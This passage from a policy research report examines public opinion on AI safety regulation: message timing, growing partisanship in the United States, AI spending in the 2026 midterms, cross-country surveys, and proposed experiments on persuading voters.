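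In 2010, Chong and Druckman reported experiments that varied the timing of opposing messages. Messages received together tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest message, because earlier arguments came to mind less easily. But people who had thought carefully about the first message and formed an opinion at the time tended to keep that opinion when they heard the other side.

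Suppose a voter reads in March that an untested AI system could escape its developers' control, and in April that safety tests would help China. If they had read both on the same day, they might have weighed one danger against the other. By April, they may remember only that they read something worrying about AI, and the argument about China could decide whether they support the tests.

This pattern can reverse when people choose what they read. In their own experiment on health care policy, Druckman and colleagues let some participants choose what to read between the first message and the last. These participants tended to keep the opinion they had formed after the first message and reject the last message, apparently because they had looked for information that agreed with their opinion. People also choose much of what they read about AI, so the first message could matter more in real life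 than experiments without that choice suggest.

Research on AI provides only hints about these effects. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement gave people both arguments at once and raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, almost exactly the sum of the two one-sided statements' effects (−2.6 + 6.7 = +4.1). We would expect this if people weighed both arguments and found the pessimistic one stronger. But the margin of error is more than two points, and the balanced politician also promised different policies, so the match may be a coincidence.

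Polls that give both sides' arguments, such as the University of Maryland survey, show that support can be high after people hear objections. They don't show whether support would still be high if people heard the arguments in favour first and the objections two weeks later.

### A test over several weeks

Researchers could answer these questions by testing a safety message and a rival message, such as a warning about lost innovation, in two sessions ten days apart. They would describe the same safety rule to everyone and randomly divide participants into six groups.

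| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated text | Unrelated text |
| Safety only | Safety message | Unrelated text |
| Rival only | Unrelated text | Rival message |
| Both together | Both messages | Unrelated text |
| Safety first | Safety message | Rival message |
| Rival first | Rival message | Safety message |

The unrelated texts should be equally long and have similar comprehension questions, so that finishing takes the same patience in every group. Participants would give their views on the rule after each session and again a month later.

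A campaign can claim that its message wins durable support only if the safety-only group is still more supportive than the control group after a month. The safety-first group must also be more supportive than the rival-only group, which would show that the message helps against opposition. If the rival-first group is more supportive than the safety-first group, the latest message has the advantage, and a campaign should save much of its budget for the weeks before a vote. If the safety-first group is more supportive, the campaign should try to reach people before its opponents do.

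Some participants should also be free to choose articles between the sessions, since choice may determine whether the first or the last message has more influence. Others should receive the safety message several times, to test whether repetition makes its effect fade more slowly.

Such a study would need about 9,000 people in the final survey, with about 1,500 in each of the six basic groups, enough to detect a five-point difference. If only a quarter of participants came back, roughly the proportion in Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit about 36,000.

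The researchers should also give each group its own link to the same petition so they can count real signatures by group. With only about 3% of people signing, they could detect a message that doubled the rate but would probably miss one that raised it to 3.5%.

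## Whether AI safety is becoming a partisan issue

Voters can also turn against a safety rule for reasons that have little to do with what the rule does. If one party makes AI safety its cause, the other party's supporters may come to oppose it, even if they have heard no new argument against it.

Whether AI safety is becoming a partisan issue depends on which opinion we look at. Concern about AI, support for particular rules, trust in AI companies and trust in the government to regulate them can each become partisan at a different speed. Someone who distrusts the government may still want it to do more about AI, so a growing gap between the parties in trust in the government doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree about safety rules.

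### The gaps between the parties

Republicans had been more worried about AI than Democrats for several years, but the parties' levels of concern were almost identical by June 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Trust in the government changed more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that Republicans trusted it less than Democrats did in 2024, but that the reverse was true by February 2026. Recent figures on support for rules come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, and from the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, which gives party results from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey.

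| Opinion | Source | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| | | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 2026 | 53% | 77% |
| Supports a formal review of the most advanced models before release | Star-Telegram | 2026 | 64% | 76% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
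| | | 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | | 2026 | 61% | 74% |

Other questions about concern give mixed results. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found almost no gap in October 2025, when 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society. But in the Annenberg survey a few months later, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. By September 2026, Democrats were also 22 points more likely than Republicans to say in Labow's poll that AI was developing too fast. That answer may partly reflect opinions of President Trump, who opposed slowing down, so it doesn't prove that Democrats have become more worried about the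 technology itself.

Majorities of both parties want more regulation. The parties differ by 24 points when people judge whether the government has done enough, but by 12 when they judge a formal review process. People may answer the first question by grading the Trump administration, while the second describes a policy, which probably accounts for some of the difference. If each party made up about a third of the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support government tests.

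The gap becomes much larger when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight (those on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points). Only 22% of each party thought the two would have done about the same on AI regulation, so most people already favored one politician over the other on the issue.

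Republicans and Democrats had about equally little confidence in AI companies in 2024. Since then, Republicans have become more trusting and Democrats less so. The Axios Harris poll of company reputations shows a similar change. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of one point in 2026. It also ranked 15th of 100 companies overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier that year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because of this dispute, Republicans may have less goodwill toward Anthropic than toward other AI companies, or people may like it for unrelated reasons.

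The largest change was in trust in the government. In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely, a swing of 29 points. Much of this swing probably happened soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March of that year, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union. People seem to have been judging who was in charge more than how well a government can regulate AI.

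Partisan differences in trust make AI safety bills harder to draft. Many Democrats want stricter rules but distrust the administration that would enforce them, so they might oppose a law that leaves the details to federal officials. Republicans might like the same law better because it gives those officials discretion, though that could change under a new president.

### How an issue becomes partisan

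In the early 2020s, neither party had a settled position on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied what state legislators did in that period, and describe four things that can trigger a split between the parties:

- The problem definition, or what legislators think has gone wrong.
- The policy tool, such as a duty to inform people or a ban.
- The participants, such as companies, civil rights groups and academics.
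- The institutional setting, meaning the established area of policy, such as policing or insurance, in which the debate takes place.

They surveyed 129 legislators' offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced how three states came to regulate AI.

| Law | Main problem debated | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Secrecy | Opened the software's data and documents to the public | Unanimous |
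| Illinois, 2019: AI review of job interviews | Privacy and secrecy | Required employers to notify applicants and get their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the 2019 law | Racial bias | Required some employers to report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Discrimination | Required insurers to test their own systems and report the results | Party line |
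| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several social and ethical risks | Paused purchases by police and public schools | Bipartisan |

Idaho's bill started as a measure against racial bias and required proof that the software was free of it. Opponents denied that the bias existed, and the bill only narrowly passed its first committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement, which was the part of the bill that dealt most directly with unfair treatment, and argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. This change won over the Republican-dominated legislature, which passed the bill unanimously.

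The survey similarly found that majorities of both parties (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but they disagreed about how to address them. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support expanding the government's expertise in AI. Support for making companies assess the risks of certain products did not differ significantly by party. Republicans placed much more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies, while both parties were willing to hear from academics about specific ethical questions.

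In Colorado, 14 witnesses from insurance and business groups opposed the insurance bill, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for these limits, even though they included a pause on purchases, which is stricter than the self-testing in the insurance bill. Strictness alone therefore doesn't determine whether the parties split over a rule. But the topic, the witnesses and the target (first private insurers, then police and schools) all changed at once, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

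The evidence has other limits. Only about 2% of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues invited took part. The case studies cover only bills that became law, and those that failed may have been more partisan. The researchers also think the conditions for cooperation have worsened since 2022, as lobbyists became better organized and legislators shifted from requiring that people be informed to setting stronger rules.

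Campaigners for safety tests can still draw some guidance from their account. A campaigner who describes loss of control as a new danger, and calls independent scientists as witnesses, avoids most of the old disputes between the parties. Proposing a new federal agency revives the dispute about the size of government, and presenting AI as an extension of racial injustice revives the one about race. Either choice may be justified if the law needs the agency or the harm is real, but the campaigner will probably lose some Republican votes.

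### Party cues and identity

The most direct trigger is a party cue, meaning information about which party or politician backs a policy. No published experiment seems to have randomly attached party cues to an AI safety rule or a closely related technology policy. In an experiment on trade, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which parties supported a hypothetical American free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people read that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. If party cues work the same way for AI safety, a bill that becomes known as Democratic would lose support from Republicans who would otherwise have liked its contents.

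Trade has a long history in party politics, however, and voters may already associate each party with a position. Cues could have a stronger effect on opinions about AI, because fewer people have firm views on it, or a weaker one, because fewer people think the subject matters to their party. To find out, researchers could describe the same safety test to everyone and tell randomly chosen participants that Trump, Democratic leaders or both support it. A study comparing a single cue with no cue would need about 3,000 Republicans and Democrats to detect a ten-point difference between the cue's effects on the two parties.

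*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, tests a related idea. Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask what they expect AI to do. A computer would then randomly assign them to think about an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. Afterwards, everyone would divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences, and give their views on policies about economic inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. If the answers of different economic groups diverged only after people thought about their economic identity, this would suggest that how people classify the issue affects how it divides them.

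Wang planned to finish the trial on 1 November and has not published results. The trial is also too small to reliably detect any but large differences. According to the registration, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two identity groups' responses only if the difference is at least about half a standard deviation, which would be roughly 25 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Its policy questions do not cover safety tests or loss of control, so even a clear result would mainly help explain disputes over jobs and discrimination.

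### What the campaigns said in 2026

The November 2026 midterms were the first in which AI was a major subject of campaign advertising, and most of the AI advertisements were about data centres. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that between January and August, about $22 million of data-centre advertising supported Republicans running for governor or Congress, and about $21 million supported Democrats. Both parties complained that data centres get too many tax breaks and raise electricity bills. But more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where six of the nine advertisements in the race for governor attacked a Republican, Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who lost the party's runoff in June. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that the parties were competing to take the same position on data centres.

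By the general election, Democrats were spending far more than Republicans on advertisements about data centres. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that Democrats spent $140 million and Republicans $28 million. The two counts may cover different races, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large change. Republicans didn't use advertisements to defend the industry. Almost all the advertisements were negative, and the firm that tracked them could not identify any that made an openly positive case for data centres.

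Advertisements about technology more generally followed the same pattern. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns that mentioned data centres, big tech, surveillance or children's online safety. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, including technology companies' donations to Trump. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but the search terms did not include loss of control or safety tests, so the count can't show how many did.

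Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, argues that so many candidates would not have paid for this message without testing it first. The candidates probably did test it, but a message can win votes by making an opponent look corrupt, without increasing support for any rule.

One set of advertisements dealt directly with AI regulation. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, planned to spend $4 million attacking four House Republicans for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in 2025 by 99 votes to 1, so by the autumn of 2026 Democrats were campaigning against a policy that nearly every Republican senator had also voted against.

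Tomorrow Together based the advertisements on polls it had commissioned in the four districts. In those polls, Democrats led Republicans by seven to ten points on whom voters trusted to hold AI executives accountable. Ortutay and Sanders report that few people nationally thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. A question about holding executives accountable may favour Democrats, who tend to do better on questions about corporate power.

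### The money and the results

The AI industry's campaign groups worked with both parties. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that each group had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

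Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight within one party, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and the industry's money may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned in support of AI safety rules.

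After the primaries, the groups became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future entered three competitive races, and its candidates lost all three. In South Carolina, groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whom the winning Democrat called "Data Center Darline".

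Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says anger over data centres helped them. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can call several issues major factors, and *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that they cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue. Democrats might therefore have won by a similar margin without mentioning AI.

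Public First's results are the most informative because it supported candidates from both parties. According to Gage, its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, while its Republicans mostly lost. In a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, a candidate's party evidently mattered more than the support of a group that favours AI safety. All ten candidates that Tomorrow Together and its ally Guardrails Alliance targeted in the general election lost, but nine of them were Republicans, so their losses are weak evidence of the groups' influence.

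Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and 40 went against the industry. A measure has no party label, so these results are better evidence that opposition to data centres crosses party lines. They still don't show what the same voters think about testing AI systems before release.

The campaign groups expect to keep campaigning. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic", and Leading the Future said that "2028 will show who actually cares." If Guardrails Alliance succeeds mainly among Democrats, the industry's money may go to Republicans instead, giving them a reason to oppose regulation.

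### Trump and other Republican leaders

Republican voters who wanted to follow their party on AI had no clear position to follow in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month, in a speech to foreign leaders, he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

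Each statement leaves room for some precautions or some resistance to them, so a supporter could cite Trump both for and against a safety test. Concern about China is the most consistent theme in the statements. It may matter most to MAGA voters, who split evenly when they had to choose between safety and speed in Politico's poll.

Other Republican leaders have openly disagreed with Trump. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed overriding state AI laws and tried unsuccessfully to pass an AI "bill of rights". Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, called for restrictions on data centres, and Republicans in Utah worked on an AI safety bill, which the Trump administration told them it categorically opposed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that these voters favour candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm.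 As long as Republican leaders disagree, their supporters can back safety rules without feeling that they are siding with the Democrats.

### Leaders, events and messages

Events explain the changes in concern more easily than messages from party leaders do. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president. Concern among Republicans was higher still in 2023. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had given people in both parties much more reason to think about AI.

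Party leaders are a more likely cause of the changes in trust. Confidence in the government and in AI companies diverged after the presidency changed hands, and the biggest swing was on the question most closely linked to who was president. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI reassured some Republicans. It also offers another explanation, that young people lean left and worry about AI taking entry-level jobs. Age could then account for some of the gap between the parties, which researchers could check by comparing Republicans and Democrats of the same age.

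There is little evidence that arguments about AI polarize people by themselves. Battiston and colleagues tested three statements by a politician with no party and found no significant difference in their effects by ideology. Two of the statements reduced polarization on their measure. But campaign advertisements combine an argument with a party cue. A voter who repeatedly hears a Democrat blame a Republican for data centres learns something about data centres and also which party opposes them, and the polls can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the cue.

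The next change of president could help show whether the parties disagree about the rules themselves or mainly about who enforces them. If trust in the government to regulate AI depends on who is in power, a Democratic victory in 2028 would reverse the gap in trust again without any new argument about AI. If Republican support for reviewing advanced models before release then stayed near 64%, the division would still be mainly about who enforces the rules. If it fell sharply once a Democrat was in charge of the reviews, Republicans would have begun to oppose the reviews themselves as well as the people running them.

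## Whether the findings hold across countries

The main tests of messages about AI come from the United States and Western Europe. Battiston and colleagues found that their messages' effects did not differ significantly between the United States, Germany and Italy, but these are all rich democracies. There is much less evidence from countries such as Nigeria and South Korea.

### Where each country starts

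In September 2026, Gallup and Pew published surveys of 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people in Pew's survey were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality. These findings can both be true, because people can like a technology and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often felt both.

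Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center in spring 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Even where concern was low, no country had more than three in ten people who were mainly excited, and in many countries the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

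Worry is generally higher in richer countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses. In an international survey by the polling firm Public First (unrelated to the American campaign group with a similar name), Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026).

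Income can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is rich and relatively unworried. Singapore is also rich and, according to its accountancy body, ISCA, relatively unworried about jobs, although 58% of Singaporeans say AI makes them anxious. The results also depend heavily on the question asked, since Brazil ranks among the most concerned countries in Pew's survey and among the most positive in Public First's.

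Differences between groups don't always hold across countries either. Axios reports that women and older people were more concerned about AI across the 25 countries Pew surveyed. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) found that 78% of people in Britain aged 55 and over were concerned about AI, compared with 63% of those aged 18 to 24. But in Pew's American surveys, the age gap has almost disappeared.

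### Seven countries choose between policies

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, published in July 2026, is the best evidence on which rules people in different countries prefer. It covered Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. After reading a short account of the benefits and risks, each participant compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

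Safety's 12-point advantage over innovation was about four times as large as the advantage of government over technology firms or of international over national rules. This figure understates how often people chose safety over innovation, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In the other 57%, the advantage must have been about 12 / 0.57 = 21 points, so participants chose safety roughly 61% of the time.

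The results varied by country.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
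| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference (P = 0.07) | Government | National |

The Chinese preference for safety, if there is one, is probably small, because a 12-point gap would easily have shown up in a sample of about 2,000 people. The Indian result is less certain. Few people with little education took part, so the researchers counted some of them as up to 17 people each to make the sample resemble the population. These uneven weights make the sample of 2,060 about as informative, by a standard formula, as an evenly weighted sample of 300.

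Wanting regulation is also different from wanting safety to come first. Chinese participants agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, scoring 5.59 on a seven-point scale, while Indian participants agreed least (4.77). A poll with only the regulation question would make China look like the easiest place to campaign for safety rules. Part of China's high score may come from how participants there use rating scales, since they also rated every proposal in the experiment higher than participants elsewhere did.

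Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right. The difference was small, and ideology had little to do with the other preferences. This doesn't contradict the growing gap between the American parties, because the researchers combined data from all seven countries and measured ideology with three questions on economic issues such as income equality.

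Social position mattered more. The advantage of safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Officials and company leaders who judge public opinion by their own circle may therefore underestimate how much other people care about safety.

People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. But the experiment randomly varied the policies people saw, not their beliefs about risk, so it didn't test whether a frightening message would win support in all seven countries.

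### Two British tests

Stone's survey covered 2,911 British adults in December 2025, equivalent to 2,774 after weighting. Philanthropic donors paid for it, and Stone's organisation, Diffusion, advises campaigners on how to use the results. In a dial test, participants rated the persuasiveness of five recorded messages from 0 to 100, and they gave each message another rating afterwards.

| Message | Dial score at the end | Rating afterwards |
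|---|---|---|
| AI companies should get consent and pay before using creators' work | Not reported | 75.4 |
| An independent regulator should be able to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Workers and unions should have a say in how companies use AI | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Britain should keep AI under human control and prevent runaway risks | 66.1 | Above 67.1 |
| Britain should lead in trusted AI through flexible, pro-innovation rules | 68.7 | 67.1 |

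Stone sorted participants into six groups by their attitudes to AI. The message closest to what campaigners for safety tests want was about a regulator. As participants heard about the regulator's powers, scores rose by 11 to 18 points in every group, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7.

The message about innovation divided people after they had time to think. Men rated it 69.3 and women 65.0. Conservative voters rated it 71.5 and Green voters 59.3. The workers' message scored 79.4 among "Alarmed Populists", who are very worried about AI and distrust the government, and 69.6 among "Hopeful Regulators", who are more optimistic and favour strong rules. Some focus-group members supported its demands but disliked its nostalgic opening about British workers. One suggested naming call centres, hospitals and warehouses instead.

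Stone concludes that warnings about long-term risk fail to engage most people. The low dial scores support this, as does the Social Change Lab trial, where extinction ranked last. But Alarmed Populists later rated the long-term message 77, only two points below the message about a regulator. Listeners may need longer to take in an unfamiliar danger. Without a control group, the scores can't show whether any of the five messages changed support for a rule.

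Teneo, a firm that advises companies on communications, randomly divided 2,004 British adults between a control group and five groups that each read an argument of about 150 words. It then asked whether they supported increasing the use of AI in Britain. The resulting report, *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), is partly an advertisement for Teneo's services, and the firm was looking for ways to win support for AI rather than for safety rules. However, the report also includes the results for arguments that failed.

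| Argument | Support for more use of AI | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% | |
| AI will improve public services | 56% | +11 points |
| AI will make everyday life easier | 52% | +7 points |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% | +3 points |
| AI can make everyone better off | 46% | +1 point |
| Rules and testing can make AI safe | 45% | 0 points |

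With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on each difference is nearly eight points, so the effect of the public services argument is significant. It remains significant after a correction for testing five arguments. The argument about everyday life came close to significance, and the four-point gap between the two could easily be due to chance, so Teneo goes too far when it says that only one argument really changed minds.

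Support was higher after the public services argument than in the control group among Labour voters (67% vs. 53%), Conservative voters (52% vs. 47%), Reform UK voters (53% vs. 40%) and people who hadn't voted (40% vs. 32%). Teneo found no significant differences in effects between demographic groups, but the control group had only 325 people, so the test could have missed even large differences between parties.

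About six in ten readers found the reassurance about rules believable and relevant, but it didn't make people more willing to see AI used. Teneo didn't ask whether any argument changed support for regulation. Readers who learned that Britain already tests AI might have wanted stricter rules, or decided that the government had the problem under control.

Teneo also asked which drawback of AI mattered most. Unpredictable and possibly irreversible harm came first with 24%, ahead of fraud and abuse (22%) and the loss of middle-income jobs (15%). In Trippenbach and colleagues' American test, jobs came first and existential risk last. The two countries may really differ, but Teneo's description of unpredictable harm also included AI developing faster than regulation, which people can worry about without expecting extinction.

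### Information and existing rules in Germany

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, examined whether people will support rules once they know more about them, as a campaign might hope. They surveyed 1,506 people in Germany by telephone in June 2023, before the European Union adopted its AI Act. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates which answers depend on which others.

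An estimated 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI, but only 23% had heard of the EU's plans. Awareness of the plans explained 0.3% of the variation in support for legal requirements, while opinions of the plans explained 33%. Support was 93% among people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, 92% among those who found them appropriate and 73% among those who found them too strict.

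The last figure is partly circular, since anyone who opposes regulation will probably call a regulation too strict. Most people also hadn't heard of the rules before the interview, so their answers may reflect their general feelings about AI. For example, 48% of those who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable said the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected that fear.

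Among people who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media, 92% wanted legal requirements, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. News coverage may have increased support, or people who already cared about AI may have noticed more of it. These figures predate the Act's enforcement, and people whose employers have since had to comply with it may have firmer opinions, for or against.

### The gap outside North America and Europe

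We know of no framing experiments on AI safety rules from Brazil, China, India, Japan, South Korea or any African country, though some may well exist, particularly in languages other than English. For now, we can only guess whether leading with jobs or extinction works worldwide.

### Why a message may not travel

Translation can change a message's meaning. German *Sicherheit*, Portuguese *segurança* and Chinese *anquan* can all mean either safety or security, so a call for "AI safety" may sound like a call for protection against hackers. Familiarity with AI also differs between countries. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question people easily understand in one country may confuse people in another. A warning about "AI agents" could cause the same confusion.

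How people respond to a message about jobs depends on how they work and what happens when they lose their jobs. An office worker in Germany has legal protection against dismissal and can claim unemployment insurance. Most workers in India and Nigeria have informal jobs with neither, so they have more to lose. But a story about layoffs at an insurance company may seem remote to a street trader.

Trust in government affects which remedy a message should offer. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly. Chinese participants clearly preferred government rules, although some may have hesitated to choose another regulator in a survey. In Brazil, a campaigner might do better to propose tests by independent experts. The choice is harder in Britain, where Stone found that 85% wanted stronger laws but 80% distrusted the government's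 ability to control AI.

Whether a message works in another country also depends on existing law. "Nobody is checking these systems" may be a strong argument in a country without AI rules, but it is misleading in the EU. A German campaigner could instead argue that officials should enforce the law properly or that the law leaves out some dangers.

Arguments about winning a race make most sense in a country that could win. Stone tested this by randomly giving participants one of three versions of a question about how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. The first mentioned no other country, the second added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third added "before China does". Compared with the first version, the share who answered "extremely" or "very" important was ten percentage points higher when the question mentioned the United States, but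 only two points higher when it mentioned China.

Britons therefore seem to respond more to an argument about depending on America than to one about racing China. But the two versions differed in their argument as well as in the country they named. Stone also reports that the China version reduced the share by eight points among people who voted Green in 2024, and warns that naming the wrong rival backfires. If Green voters made up 6% of the sample, only about 55 of them saw each version, and the margin of error is nearly 20 points. The question was about building British AI, so the results don't show how either argument would affect support for safety tests.

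National laws give countries without frontier developers only limited control. South Africa can ban the sale of an untested system, but it can't stop a company from building one in California. This may be one reason why South Africans and Brazilians preferred international rules while Americans had no clear preference. A message about loss of control might work better in such countries if it asked for a treaty instead of a national law.

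### An experiment in six countries

Researchers could test whether messages have similar effects across countries by running the same experiment in the United States, China, Germany, South Korea, Brazil and Nigeria. All participants would read about a rule requiring independent experts to test a powerful AI system before a company can offer it in their country. One group would then read a message about jobs, another would read a message about loss of control, and a control group would read an unrelated text.

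For each message, half the group should read a careful translation of an English text, and the other half should read a text on the same theme by local writers. If only the local version worked, the problem would be the translation's wording rather than the theme.

Participants should choose between the rule and a realistic alternative, because people in different countries use rating scales differently. The researchers should ask the same question again a month later. In Nigeria, they should interview people in person as well as online, so they don't reach only the people with the best internet access.

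Detecting a five-point difference between a message's effects in two countries takes about 3,000 people per group in each country. With three groups and six countries, the experiment would need 54,000 people. That sample would also be large enough to detect a five-point difference between the translated and local versions within one country. Six countries make 15 pairs to compare, so the researchers should preregister the few comparisons that matter most, such as the effect of the jobs message in Germany and the United States.

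Even if the results clearly differed between those two countries, the researchers couldn't tell why, because the countries also differ in labour law, trust, existing AI rules and much else. The researchers should therefore also vary a suspected cause within each country. They could tell a random half of every group that the government would choose the experts, and the other half that a body independent of the government would. If a message worked in Brazil only when the independent body was to choose the experts, distrust of the government would be a likely reason. With the groups split in half, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more within a country.

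## What would make safety rules lastingly legitimate

A safety rule that is popular when legislators pass it may not last, because its drawbacks may appear only after voters have forgotten the campaign. Its survival depends partly on its legitimacy, meaning public acceptance that lawmakers made the rule properly and that people should follow it even if they dislike it.

Polls on AI mostly measure popularity. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 71% of voters supported a law requiring safety tests before release and 13% opposed it. These figures don't show whether opponents would want companies to obey the law if it passed, or whether supporters would still back it if a test delayed a product they wanted.

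### Three sources of legitimacy

Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, describes legitimacy as a shared sense that people ought to comply with a policy even when it goes against their interests and they could easily avoid punishment. An AI company might get around a testing rule by calling a new system a minor update to one that had already passed. The company will probably face more pressure not to do this if its staff and customers consider the rule legitimate.

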